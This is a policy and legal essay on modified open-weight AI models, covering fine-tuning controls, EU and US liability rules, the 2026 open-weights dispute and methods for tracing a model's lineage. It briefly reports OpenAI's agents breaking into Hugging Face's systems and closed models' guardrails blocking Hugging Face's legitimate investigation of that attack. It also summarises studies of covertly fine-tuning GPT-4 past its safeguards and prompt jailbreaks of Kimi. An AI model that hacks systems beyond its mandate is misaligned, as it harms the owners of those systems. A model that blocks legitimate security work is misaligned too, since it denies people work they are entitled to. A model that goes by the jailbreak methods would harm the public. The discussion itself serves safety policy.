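An original developer that sells fine-tuning through an interface can vet customers, inspect their data and cap the amount of training. Williams and colleagues suggest requiring extra checks when fine-tuning uses more than 10% of the original training compute.

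Developers' controls on fine-tuning can fail. In one study, researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its interface to act on harmful instructions, and got past both the inspection of training data and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Another study found that ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so an inspector who finds nothing wrong with the data can't assume that the resulting model is safe.

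The developer can also forbid certain modifications in its licence, or withhold the weights. According to The Next Web, Anthropic withholds the weights of its cybersecurity models but lets vetted organisations use the models to find and fix security flaws through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Most of these measures stop working once the weights are public:

| Measure | While the developer keeps the weights | After it publishes them |
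|---|---|---|
| Testing modified versions | It can fix or withdraw the model after a bad result | It can only improve the next version |
| Inspecting and capping fine-tuning | It can check every job, though some harmful ones get through | No effect, because modifiers use their own machines |
| Vetting customers | It can refuse or end access at any time | It can check people who download from it, but not those who get a copy elsewhere |
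| Monitoring use | It can see requests and block them | It sees only the use of its own service |
| Licence terms | It can close the customer's account | It has to find the person and sue |
| Training the model to refuse | Customers can weaken refusals only through the interface | Anyone with the weights can remove them |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Customers would have to add it back through the interface | Modifiers would have to find the material and train the model on it |

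Only the last two measures are part of the model itself, so every copy includes them. Restoring knowledge that a model lacks is harder than removing its refusals, so careful selection of training data probably protects a published model for longer than refusals do. Developers who plan to publish a model therefore have to do most of their safety work beforehand, and should assume that someone will remove the refusals.

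### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for providers of models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it promise to follow its measures as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act.

The chapter has no separate rules for derivatives, but signatories must consider modifications throughout the risk assessment. Their tests must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the malicious users they are worried about could, including by fine-tuning. They must also check whether their safeguards survive "fine-tuning attacks" and make them robust enough for the way they plan to release the model. Their decision on whether the risk is acceptable must include a safety margin for later improvements in the model's abilities and for people disabling safeguards. If the risk is too high,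 they must reduce it before going ahead, for example by tightening the licence, or not release the model.

The reference to how the company releases the model matters especially for open weights. For a closed model, a company could argue that its checks catch most harmful fine-tuning. Once the weights are published, an attacker can easily make as many fine-tuning attempts as they like. A company planning to publish the weights would therefore probably have to show that the risk is acceptable even with the model's refusals removed. The result would resemble SB 1047, which would have required reasonable care over derivatives.

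Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider isn't expected to foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change systemic risk. This implies that it should be able to foresee at least some effects of smaller modifications, which are the great majority.

After release, signatories must keep gathering information about how people use the model. The chapter suggests watching software repositories and social media, and collecting reports of licence breaches. Signatories must also tell modifiers how to report serious incidents to them or to the authorities. Their duty to protect the weights from theft ends when they publish the weights, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

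### Safety terms in an open licence

The EU's exemption for free and open-source models also depends on licence terms. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it without paying.

The European Commission accepts some licence conditions. The developer can verify users' identity before they download the model, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country. It can also require users to credit it and to distribute the model and modified versions under the same or comparable terms. But a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence above a certain number of users.

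A licence may also contain safety terms that restrict use in areas where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restrictions must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A ban on using the model to develop chemical weapons would presumably meet these requirements.

A ban on removing the model's refusals is more doubtful, because the exception covers restrictions on use, and the European Commission describes modification as a right to alter the model without payment "or other restrictions". A cautious developer could instead forbid people to use a version in particular dangerous fields if it lacks safeguards.

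This uncertainty affects only models without systemic risk, because a model with systemic risk cannot have the exemption under any licence. The developer of such a model therefore doesn't lose the exemption by forbidding people to remove the safeguards. The ban would still deter only people who expected the developer to find and sue them.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), its release prompted American companies to organise to defend open weights. The Trump administration had been considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of distilling American models.

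On 24 July, supporters issued Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". More than 70 companies signed early on. Google and OpenAI joined after initially abstaining, and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270 signatories.

The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model themselves or depending on a single supplier. They also see security benefits, because outsiders can examine an open model for flaws and defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but still want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

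Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only leading AI company that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July in an Anthropic post (2026). He denied ever wanting a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little for security, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

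Amodei instead proposed tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubts that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that would take years to defend against.

Each side has accused, or could accuse, the other of self-interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and White House adviser David Sacks was among those who suggested that it was using safety to protect its business. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang championed the letter, sells chips to companies that run open models. Replit, which makes programming software, also signed the letter, and its president told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. These motives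 are a reason to examine each argument closely, but they don't show which is right.

There is some evidence for both views on security. CBS News reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate an attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents, after closed models' guardrails blocked the work as a suspected attack. It also reported that researchers at the security company Mindgard used only prompts to get past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and obtain instructions for making bombs and nerve agents. Prompts can defeat closed models' safeguards too, but the company running a closed model has a chance to notice. Anthropic, for example, found and banned accounts that were using Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Moonshot cannot see what people do with copies of its model on their own machines.

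Neither side wants a ban, so they mainly disagree about whether evidence of danger should come before or after release. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense when a maker can withdraw its product, but it is a poor rule for the worst risks of open-weight models because developers cannot take those models back.

Testing before release has a different weakness, which Amodei acknowledges. It would have to be global to work. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models are just over four months behind the best closed American ones. If Chinese developers keep releasing open-weight models, an American rule might delay a dangerous one by only a few months. That could be long enough to fix many software flaws, but it would not help much against a biological threat that takes years to counter.

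The administration has mostly sided with the letter's signatories. In the summer it told developers that open-weight models would not go through the government's voluntary safety tests, according to a Reuters report cited in *開放權重AI模型 再成華府焦點*, an article by Taiwan's UDN. In November a White House official repeated the administration's support for open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Huang has since moved closer to Amodei on testing. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, he called for "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" for both open and closed models.

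## Who is liable when a modified model causes harm

Most of the rules described so far are duties that a company owes to a regulator. The regulator may fine a company that breaks them, but the fine does not compensate people the model has injured. They have to sue under product liability and tort law, most of which predates AI. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do not govern these claims, so a firm whose fine-tuning falls far below the one-third threshold, and which therefore has no duties as a provider, can still have to pay damages.

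The two bodies of law affect each other. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury they suffered. Hacker and Holweg expect national judges to use the AI Act as a guide to how careful a company should have been, even for uses the Act does not class as high-risk.

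### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products whether or not they were careless. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service from that day on. The original text covered products released "after 9 December", which left products released that day under neither the old directive nor the new one, until the European Union corrected it in May 2026. A model released in 2025 stays under the old directive, but a chatbot that a firm builds on that model in 2027 comes under the new one.

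The directive lists software as a product. Recital 13 adds that the developer of an AI system should be treated as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). No article defines software, so a court may have to decide whether a file of model weights alone counts as software. Hacker and Holweg assume that the directive covers models as well as systems.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after release.

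Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. A firm that loses its records because of a modified model has no claim, and neither does a job applicant whom the model ranks unfairly. For those harms, Hacker and Holweg point to national tort law. In 2013, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act against defamatory autocomplete suggestions once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg think the same reasoning extends to companies that fine-tune a generative model or make one publicly available. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims under national law but withdrew it.

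The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a student who posts a fine-tuned model as a hobby is safe from claims under it. A company that supplies software for free in the course of business is still acting commercially and is not exempt. Moonshot publishes its models' weights but also sells access to them, so it would probably not be exempt.

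### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. If product safety law already sets a threshold for substantial modification, courts use that threshold. If it sets none, a modification is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
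- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Neither condition mentions compute, so a small fine-tune that weakens a model's refusals could qualify.

Hacker and Holweg would fill the gap with the AI Act's definition of substantial modification, because the Act is the more specific safety law. A new provider under the Act would then automatically be a new manufacturer under the directive. But the Act's definition does not fit an ordinary customer-support chatbot, which never goes through a conformity assessment. A court could reasonably decide that the Act sets no threshold for such a chatbot and apply the two conditions instead. The EU's general safety rules for consumer products contain nearly the same conditions, so applying those rules would rarely change the result.

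The phrase "outside the manufacturer's control" is harder to apply to open-weight models. A manufacturer has control over a modification if it "authorises or consents to" someone else making it, and most open licences let anyone modify the model. Read literally, the rule could put every fine-tune within the original developer's control. The modifier would then not count as a manufacturer under this rule, and the developer could not argue that the defect arose after release. The developer would be liable for thousands of versions it had never seen. Legislators probably did not want this, and a court could avoid it by requiring consent to the particular change. The literal reading fits better when a company sells fine-tuning of its closed model, because the company keeps the altered weights and can update them.

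A modifier has a defence if the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence works well for someone who replaced a car's brakes when the airbag is faulty. A fine-tuned model has no separate parts like these, because any answer may depend on all of its weights, including an adapter's. The modifier's best evidence would be a test showing that the base model gives the same harmful answer.

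Many modifiers cannot use the defence about unaffected parts, because it exists only for people who become manufacturers by modifying someone else's product. A company that develops a product, sells one under its own name, or develops one for its own use is an ordinary manufacturer. If a firm puts a fine-tuned model inside its own chatbot, the model is a component of the firm's product. The firm is liable for damage from defective components that it built in, including a free model from an exempt hobbyist. The defence therefore suits a company that fine-tunes and redistributes a model better than one that builds a service on it.

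### Several defendants and the problem of proof

The original developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component unless it shows that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model, or that the defect comes from the design of the finished product. If the developer and the firm are both liable, the claimant can collect the whole sum from either, and whoever pays can then try to recover a share from the other. A third party's contribution, such as a hacker's tampering with the chatbot, does not reduce what the claimant receives, but the claimant's own fault can.

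Manufacturers outside the EU are harder to sue, so the directive also makes their importers and authorised representatives liable. When a claimant cannot identify any responsible company in the EU, a distributor has one month to name either such a company or its own supplier, and is liable if it does not. A website that hosts models commercially might count as a distributor, and would then need to know who uploaded them.

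Claimants would struggle to prove much about a model they cannot inspect. Once they have made the claim plausible, the court can therefore order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

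A company can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence would become less useful to modifiers each year, because researchers have already published evidence that harmless-looking fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Claims normally expire ten years after a product's release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. If a product is substantially modified, the ten years start again when the modified version reaches the market.

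### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American liability law comes mainly from state courts, so it varies by state. To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury, and that each of these is more likely than not. According to Lawfare, courts could apply negligence law to developers who design or test a model carelessly and to companies that carelessly use a model somebody else trained. Many states also have strict liability for defective products, which requires no proof of carelessness but generally applies only to businesses that sell or distribute products.

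An original developer's responsibility depends partly on what it could foresee. Misuse of its product does not by itself defeat a claim against the developer. In a 1995 case that Hacker and Holweg cite, an Ohio court observed that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. Developers of open-weight models foresee fine-tuning, since they publish the weights partly to encourage it.

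The component-parts rule gives developers of base models some protection. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement* of product liability, an influential summary of case law, a component's maker is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. Otherwise, a company that sells sound general-purpose parts does not have to supervise what its customers build. A base model resembles such a part, although claimants could dispute whether a model is "sound" if an afternoon of fine-tuning can remove its safeguards.

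Substantial alteration is another defence. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court ruled for the maker of a moulding machine after a factory cut a hole in the machine's safety gate and a worker was injured. The same court limited the defence in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a grocery store had removed the guard from a meat grinder. It held that even if the alteration defeats a claim over the grinder's design, the manufacturer may still have had a duty to warn of the danger of using it without the guard. A model's refusals protect against harm in a similar way, and many modifiers remove them. On this reasoning, a developer that knows how easily fine-tuning weakens refusals would be wise to warn modifiers prominently.

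In the leading cases reviewed in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), courts have so far applied none of these rules to a downloaded model that someone else fine-tuned. The closest case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over the suicide of a 14-year-old who used a chatbot on Character.AI. In 2025 the judge allowed the case to proceed, treated the chatbot as a product and declined, at that stage, to hold that its output was protected speech. Google did not run the service, but it remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The ruling leaves open how much a base model's developer must know about the product to be liable, and a company that publishes weights usually knows far less than Google allegedly did.

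### Proposals in Congress

On 1 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the existing federal hacking statute to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would also make developers civilly and criminally liable for failing to build reasonable safeguards into an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. MeriTalk's account mentions no rule for modified models. If the bill has none, it would be unclear whether safeguards that a modifier could remove were "reasonable", and whether the modifier would count as a developer.

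The other proposal is a duty of care that Senate leaders were still negotiating in September. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would owe this duty to a regulator, and Reuters described no right for victims to sue and no provision on modified versions. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Hawley also chaired a hearing on 30 September, where he called for ordinary product liability for AI developers, but that it closed without agreement on next steps.

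On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat published a framework on catastrophic risks the same day (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

An older U.S. Senate bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced it in 2025. A company that uses or operates a system (a "deployer") would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified that system. The original developer would not be strictly liable for harm "solely caused" by the modification, but it could still be liable for negligent design or a missing warning.

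Under the bill, a change would count as a substantial modification only if the original developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and if it altered the system's purpose, function, design or use. Ordinary fine-tuning of an open-weight model under a permissive licence is both authorised and expected, so it would not meet this test. The EU directive has a similar problem. A claimant could still argue that the modifier was also a developer, because the bill counts whoever "designs" a system as a developer and includes fine-tuning in design.

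If the developer is insolvent or American courts have no jurisdiction over it, the bill also allows the deployer to be held liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. A firm using a Chinese open-weight model could therefore have to pay for harm caused by the original developer's mistakes as well as its own.

### A customer-support chatbot gives dangerous advice

Suppose a firm that sells swimming-pool supplies fine-tunes an open-weight model on a billion tokens of old support conversations to make its answers friendlier. The firm does not retest whether the model refuses dangerous requests. A customer asks the firm's chatbot whether mixing chlorine with an acid cleaner would clear a green pool faster. The base model would have refused and warned about toxic gas, but the fine-tuned model suggests proportions. The customer mixes the chemicals and spends a week in hospital.

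In the EU, the customer has a strong claim against the firm. The firm developed the chatbot and put it into service under its own name, so it is the manufacturer even if the fine-tuning was not a substantial modification. Pool owners foreseeably ask about mixing chemicals, and they would not expect a pool company's chatbot to recommend making chlorine gas. The customer could also ask the court to order disclosure of the training data and test results.

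The claim against the original developer is much weaker. The developer's model refused the question at release, so the developer can argue that the defect did not yet exist. The customer would have to argue that the base model was already defective because ordinary fine-tuning so easily undid its refusals. For disputes like this, Hacker and Holweg propose putting the same requests to the base model and checking whether it produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases.

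Suppose experts ask both models the customer's question 1,000 times. If the base model gives the dangerous answer twice and the fine-tuned model 120 times, the fine-tuning is clearly responsible, and on their approach only the firm is liable. If the base model gives it 60 times, both companies contributed. A court could use such figures to divide the cost between them. The share of dangerous answers that the fine-tuning added would be

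(120 − 60) ÷ 120 = 50%.

The customer could still collect full damages from either company. But Hacker and Holweg's approach is too lenient on the firm if both models give the answer equally often. They would then hold the original developer liable, whereas the directive keeps the firm liable too, as the manufacturer of a chatbot with a defective component. Their test also does not account for the possibility that fragile safeguards are themselves a defect.

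In the United States, the customer would probably sue the firm for negligence. A jury could easily find that a company selling hazardous chemicals should have tested a retrained chatbot on questions about mixing them. Strict liability is less certain, because a state court might treat the chatbot as a service, or its answer as information, rather than a product. The original developer would invoke the component-parts rule and argue that the model had been substantially altered. The customer would reply that the developer foresaw that retraining would weaken the model's safeguards and gave no warning.

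Changing one fact at a time alters who is likely to pay:

| Change to the case | EU directive | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The base model gives the same dangerous answer | Firm and original developer, jointly | Firm; the developer loses its alteration defence |
| A hobbyist made the base model and published it non-commercially | Firm only | Firm; the hobbyist could face a negligence claim but probably not strict liability |
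| The firm fine-tuned a closed model through the developer's interface | Firm, and probably the developer, which kept control | Firm; the developer may have taken a substantial part in the integration |
| The chatbot destroys the customer's business records | No claim under the directive | Possible, though many states limit tort claims for purely economic loss |

### What contracts can and cannot change

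Companies in the chain can agree in advance on who bears the final cost. A warranty is a promise about the model, for example that it passed certain safety tests, and the buyer can sue if the promise is untrue. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other party if somebody sues it. A disclaimer removes promises or limits liability. A notice clause requires anyone who changes a model to record the change, which makes it easier to work out whose change caused the harm. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many open-weight models use, requires notices in modified files and provides the model without warranty.

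Large suppliers usually have more bargaining power. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one major provider's updated commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A firm that downloads free weights has even less protection, because it rarely negotiates with the developer.

The contract between the two companies does not bind the injured customer, who did not sign it. Suppose the customer in the example wins €200,000 from the pool company, and the model's supplier had agreed to indemnify the pool company for up to €20,000. The pool company owes the customer the full €200,000 and can recover at most €20,000 from the supplier. If the pool company is bankrupt, the indemnity may not help the customer.

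The firm cannot rely on a disclaimer in the chatbot's terms of use to avoid liability. The EU directive bars companies from contracting out of their liability to an injured person, and American courts generally refuse to enforce disclaimers against product claims for personal injury. The *AI LEAD Act* would also void terms between developers and deployers that unreasonably limit liability. SB 1047 contained a similar ban on shifting liability through contracts.

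The EU directive lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agree not to seek reimbursement from that company if the software proves defective. A two-person startup that sells fine-tuned models could ask its larger customers for such a waiver, but an injured person could still sue the startup directly.

### Hilbert's proposal to follow the human choices

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks that courts already have most of the tools they need and lack only a consistent way to use them. Hilbert has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI. The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, starts from the observation that every machine learning system pursues an objective that a person chose. It then divides the human decisions behind an output into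 five layers:

- Layer 0: choosing what the system optimises for;
- Layer 1: selecting data, designing the model and training it;
- Layer 2: deploying it for a particular audience, with instructions and safeguards;
- Layer 3: the user's own prompts;
- Layer 4: monitoring what happens and correcting failures.

At each layer, a court would decide whether the decision is attributable to a given party, whether it foreseeably caused the harm, and how large that party's share of the liability should be. The more specific a party's intention, the greater its responsibility. Hilbert compares a model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker chooses the die's shape but not the result of a roll, and so is responsible for risks that were foreseeable from that shape.

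In the pool example, the firm made decisions at layer 1, when it fine-tuned the model, and at layer 2, when it offered the result to customers. If it didn't answer earlier complaints, it also neglected layer 4. The original developer decided how to train the model initially and published the weights. Hilbert would reduce a developer's share of responsibility when someone downstream removes the safeguards, and suggests that adequate warnings could shift responsibility from open-source developers to those who deploy and use their models.

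Hilbert concedes that each company's share is hard to prove in a long supply chain, such as one where one company supplies the data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. One suggested remedy comes from American law on toxic waste, under which a polluter that wants to pay for only part of the clean-up has to prove how small its part was. Others are a fund like the one for vaccine injuries, which often pays without a finding that the vaccine was to blame, and pooled insurance like that of nuclear operators. Hilbert also wants courts to presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care. The EU directive's presumptions already do this in part.

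The evidence may not support such fine distinctions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that harms can be hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. Hilbert's presumption of defect eases this problem for the victim, but it does not settle how a court should split the damages among five modifiers who each changed the same weights.

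A deeper objection is that intention helps little in deciding the hardest cases. The pool company intended to make its chatbot friendlier, and nobody in the chain chose to remove the warning about toxic gas. Hilbert can still hold the firm responsible because it should have foreseen the risk and tested for it, but that is the ordinary negligence standard. Tracing the layers helps a court list the possible defendants and the decisions each of them made, but the parties would dispute how much a company should have foreseen about someone else's later training, which tracing does not settle.

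Courts applying existing law may also ignore some of the decisions that Hilbert's layers cover. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that after a road accident, courts consider whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. By the same logic, a judge might examine how a developer tested its model but not whether it should have published the weights, which is often the most consequential decision for an open-weight model.

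Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center accept more of this gap than Hilbert does. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how they borrow from medieval English animal law, which made owners answer for their dogs but largely tolerated wild foxes. They liken a low-risk open-source model that thousands of people have copied and modified to a fox, since no single organisation maintains every version. They would hold its creator liable for deliberately releasing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. For dangerous systems without an identifiable owner, they want preventive regulation. One of them, Jordi Weinstock, suggests digital "dog tags" that record who owns a system and what it may do.

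## How a modified model is traced to its source

The digital "dog tags" that Jordi Weinstock suggests would work only if a model's maker attached one and nobody who copied the model removed it. Someone who has broken a licence or the law has a reason to remove it, so investigators may have to infer a model's origin from the model itself.

Several of the rules on derivatives depend on knowing which model a derivative came from. The EU's one-third rule compares a modifier's compute with the base model's, so a regulator that doesn't know the base model cannot apply it. SB 53 adds the compute of earlier training runs to the total, so a company can make its model look smaller than it is by concealing those runs. Someone suing an original developer has to show that the product that caused the harm contained the developer's model.

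Companies need the same information for their own reasons. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a startup that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained its own, to avoid its licence terms. The paper also points out that when an audit finds a flaw in a base model, an organisation has to work out which of its other models are derived from it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of a customer who pays a contractor to fine-tune a particular model but can use the result only through an interface, and so cannot see whether the contractor used the right model.

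Flaws also pass from a base model to its derivatives, but not the other way. Ogawa and colleagues cite research in which prompts designed to break a base model's safeguards worked better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts designed for unrelated models. An investigator tracing such a flaw needs to know which models are related and which came first.

### What model-sharing sites record

On Hugging Face, uploaders can name a derivative's base model in the model card, the documentation page that accompanies the files. The entry is optional, and Ogawa and colleagues note that the site has no way to verify it.

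Researchers who map families of models depend on uploaders to declare the base model. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, started from the 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025 and kept the 148,729 that at least one user had liked. They then followed the declared bases back to earlier models, which added about 3,500 ancestors. Even counting datasets that an ancestor had declared, they could link only 39,942 of the models to any training data. An undeclared base stops this kind of search, because a derivative whose uploader left the field empty looks the same in the records as a model trained from scratch.

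The text of a model card sometimes identifies the base model when the card's base-model field does not. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that searched the cards of 2,055 derivatives for the names of other models, without using the base-model field. The program found the correct base for 54.3% of the derivatives.

Documentation also gets thinner from parent to child. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, built family trees from the declared links among 1.86 million models. A parent's model card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of the derivatives had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text. In 15% of the 320,065 links where they compared licences, the child's licence differed from its parent's. Licences tended to change from restrictive to permissive, sometimes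 contrary to the parent's terms. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of all models, whereas *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that more than 60% have none. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but on either count, hundreds of thousands of models have no card.

Popular models are not much better documented. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool to compile machine-readable inventories of the origins, licences and data of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. Every inventory had the required structure, but the fields specific to AI, such as known limitations, were often weak or empty. Practitioners interviewed for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) named scattered registries and undocumented base models as the worst obstacles to tracing a model's lineage.

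Where the links between models are known, most chains are short. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) covers 109,211 models, most in chains of no more than two steps, though the longest chain had 40. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from their starting point. An undeclared step would shorten or break a chain in such counts, so the real chains are probably longer.

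161 base models account for 90.1% of the same 109,211 models, so an investigator with an unlabelled derivative can start with a fairly short list of likely ancestors.

### Comparing what two models answer

The test that Nikolić and colleagues designed needs only the ability to send a model prompts and read its answers, so it also works on closed models. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's habits in place. For two models, the measure of similarity is

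*μ* = (prompts on which both choose the same next token) ÷ (all prompts).

Unrelated models also agree quite often, because they learn the same language from similar text. Among the 57 pre-trained models in one of the benchmarks, agreement averaged 33%, and the most similar pair agreed on 64% of prompts. No fixed value of *μ* can therefore prove descent, and the test compares the suspect with several models at once:

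1. Write a few thousand unfinished sentences that could continue in many ways, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
2. Measure how often the suspect model agrees with the candidate base model.
3. Measure how often the suspect agrees with each of a set of control models, which are similar in purpose to the candidate but are not the suspect's ancestors.
4. Report a derivation only if agreement with the candidate is significantly higher than with every control.

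The statistical correction in the last step keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5% or less, however many controls there are. Suppose a suspect agrees with the candidate on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%. The gap is nearly eight standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be chance. If the figures were 42% and 40%, the gap would be about 1.6 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, so the test would not identify the suspect as a derivative.

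Nikolić and colleagues tested this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. One benchmark had 10 well-known pre-trained models and 100 fine-tuned versions of them. The other had smaller models, including 383 derivatives and 148 that were apparently independent. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision (the share of reported derivations that were real) was 90–95%, and recall (the share of real derivations that the test found) was 80–90%.

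On the benchmark of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. A longer test detects fainter similarities, some of which come from shared training data or a shared specialism rather than descent. For example, two medical models from unrelated companies might look like relatives.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the benchmark of larger models and below 10% on the other, which mixed general models with specialised ones. Two programming models look unusually similar if all the controls are general chatbots. If someone relies on the test in court, the other side will probably attack the choice of controls.

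The correct answers for these benchmarks came mostly from what uploaders declared, and for some of the smaller models from names and similar weights, so a few apparent errors may be mistakes in the records. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the modifier was not trying to hide anything. A modifier who knew about the test could add noise to the model's answers, but the researchers did not measure how well that would work.

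### Comparing weights

If investigators have both sets of weights, they can compare the models without running them. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, propose a test for models made of residual blocks, the design of nearly all current language models. Each block calculates a correction and adds it to the data passing through. In the simplest case the block has one table of weights that the data enters through, *W*(in), and one that it leaves through, *W*(out). Multiplying them gives a square table for each block:

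*M* = *W*(out) × *W*(in).

Training gives these tables a strong common pattern along the diagonal. It appears in every trained model, related or not, so it is no evidence of ancestry. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract it:

*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*) ÷ *d*) × *I*,

where tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries, *d* is the number of rows and *I* is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then match up the blocks of the two models, measure how closely each pair of *R* tables points in the same direction, and average the results. A score near 1 means that the models share an ancestor, and a score near 0 means that they do not. The cut-off is the highest score that any independently trained model reaches against the same reference model.

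On two controlled benchmarks, every related pair of models scored higher than every unrelated pair (an AUROC of 1.0). Both benchmarks were small. One had 52 pairs of toy networks trained on artificial tasks. The other had 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and those pairs came from only three independently trained starting models. A much simpler comparison, the cosine similarity of the raw weights, also separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly on both benchmarks.

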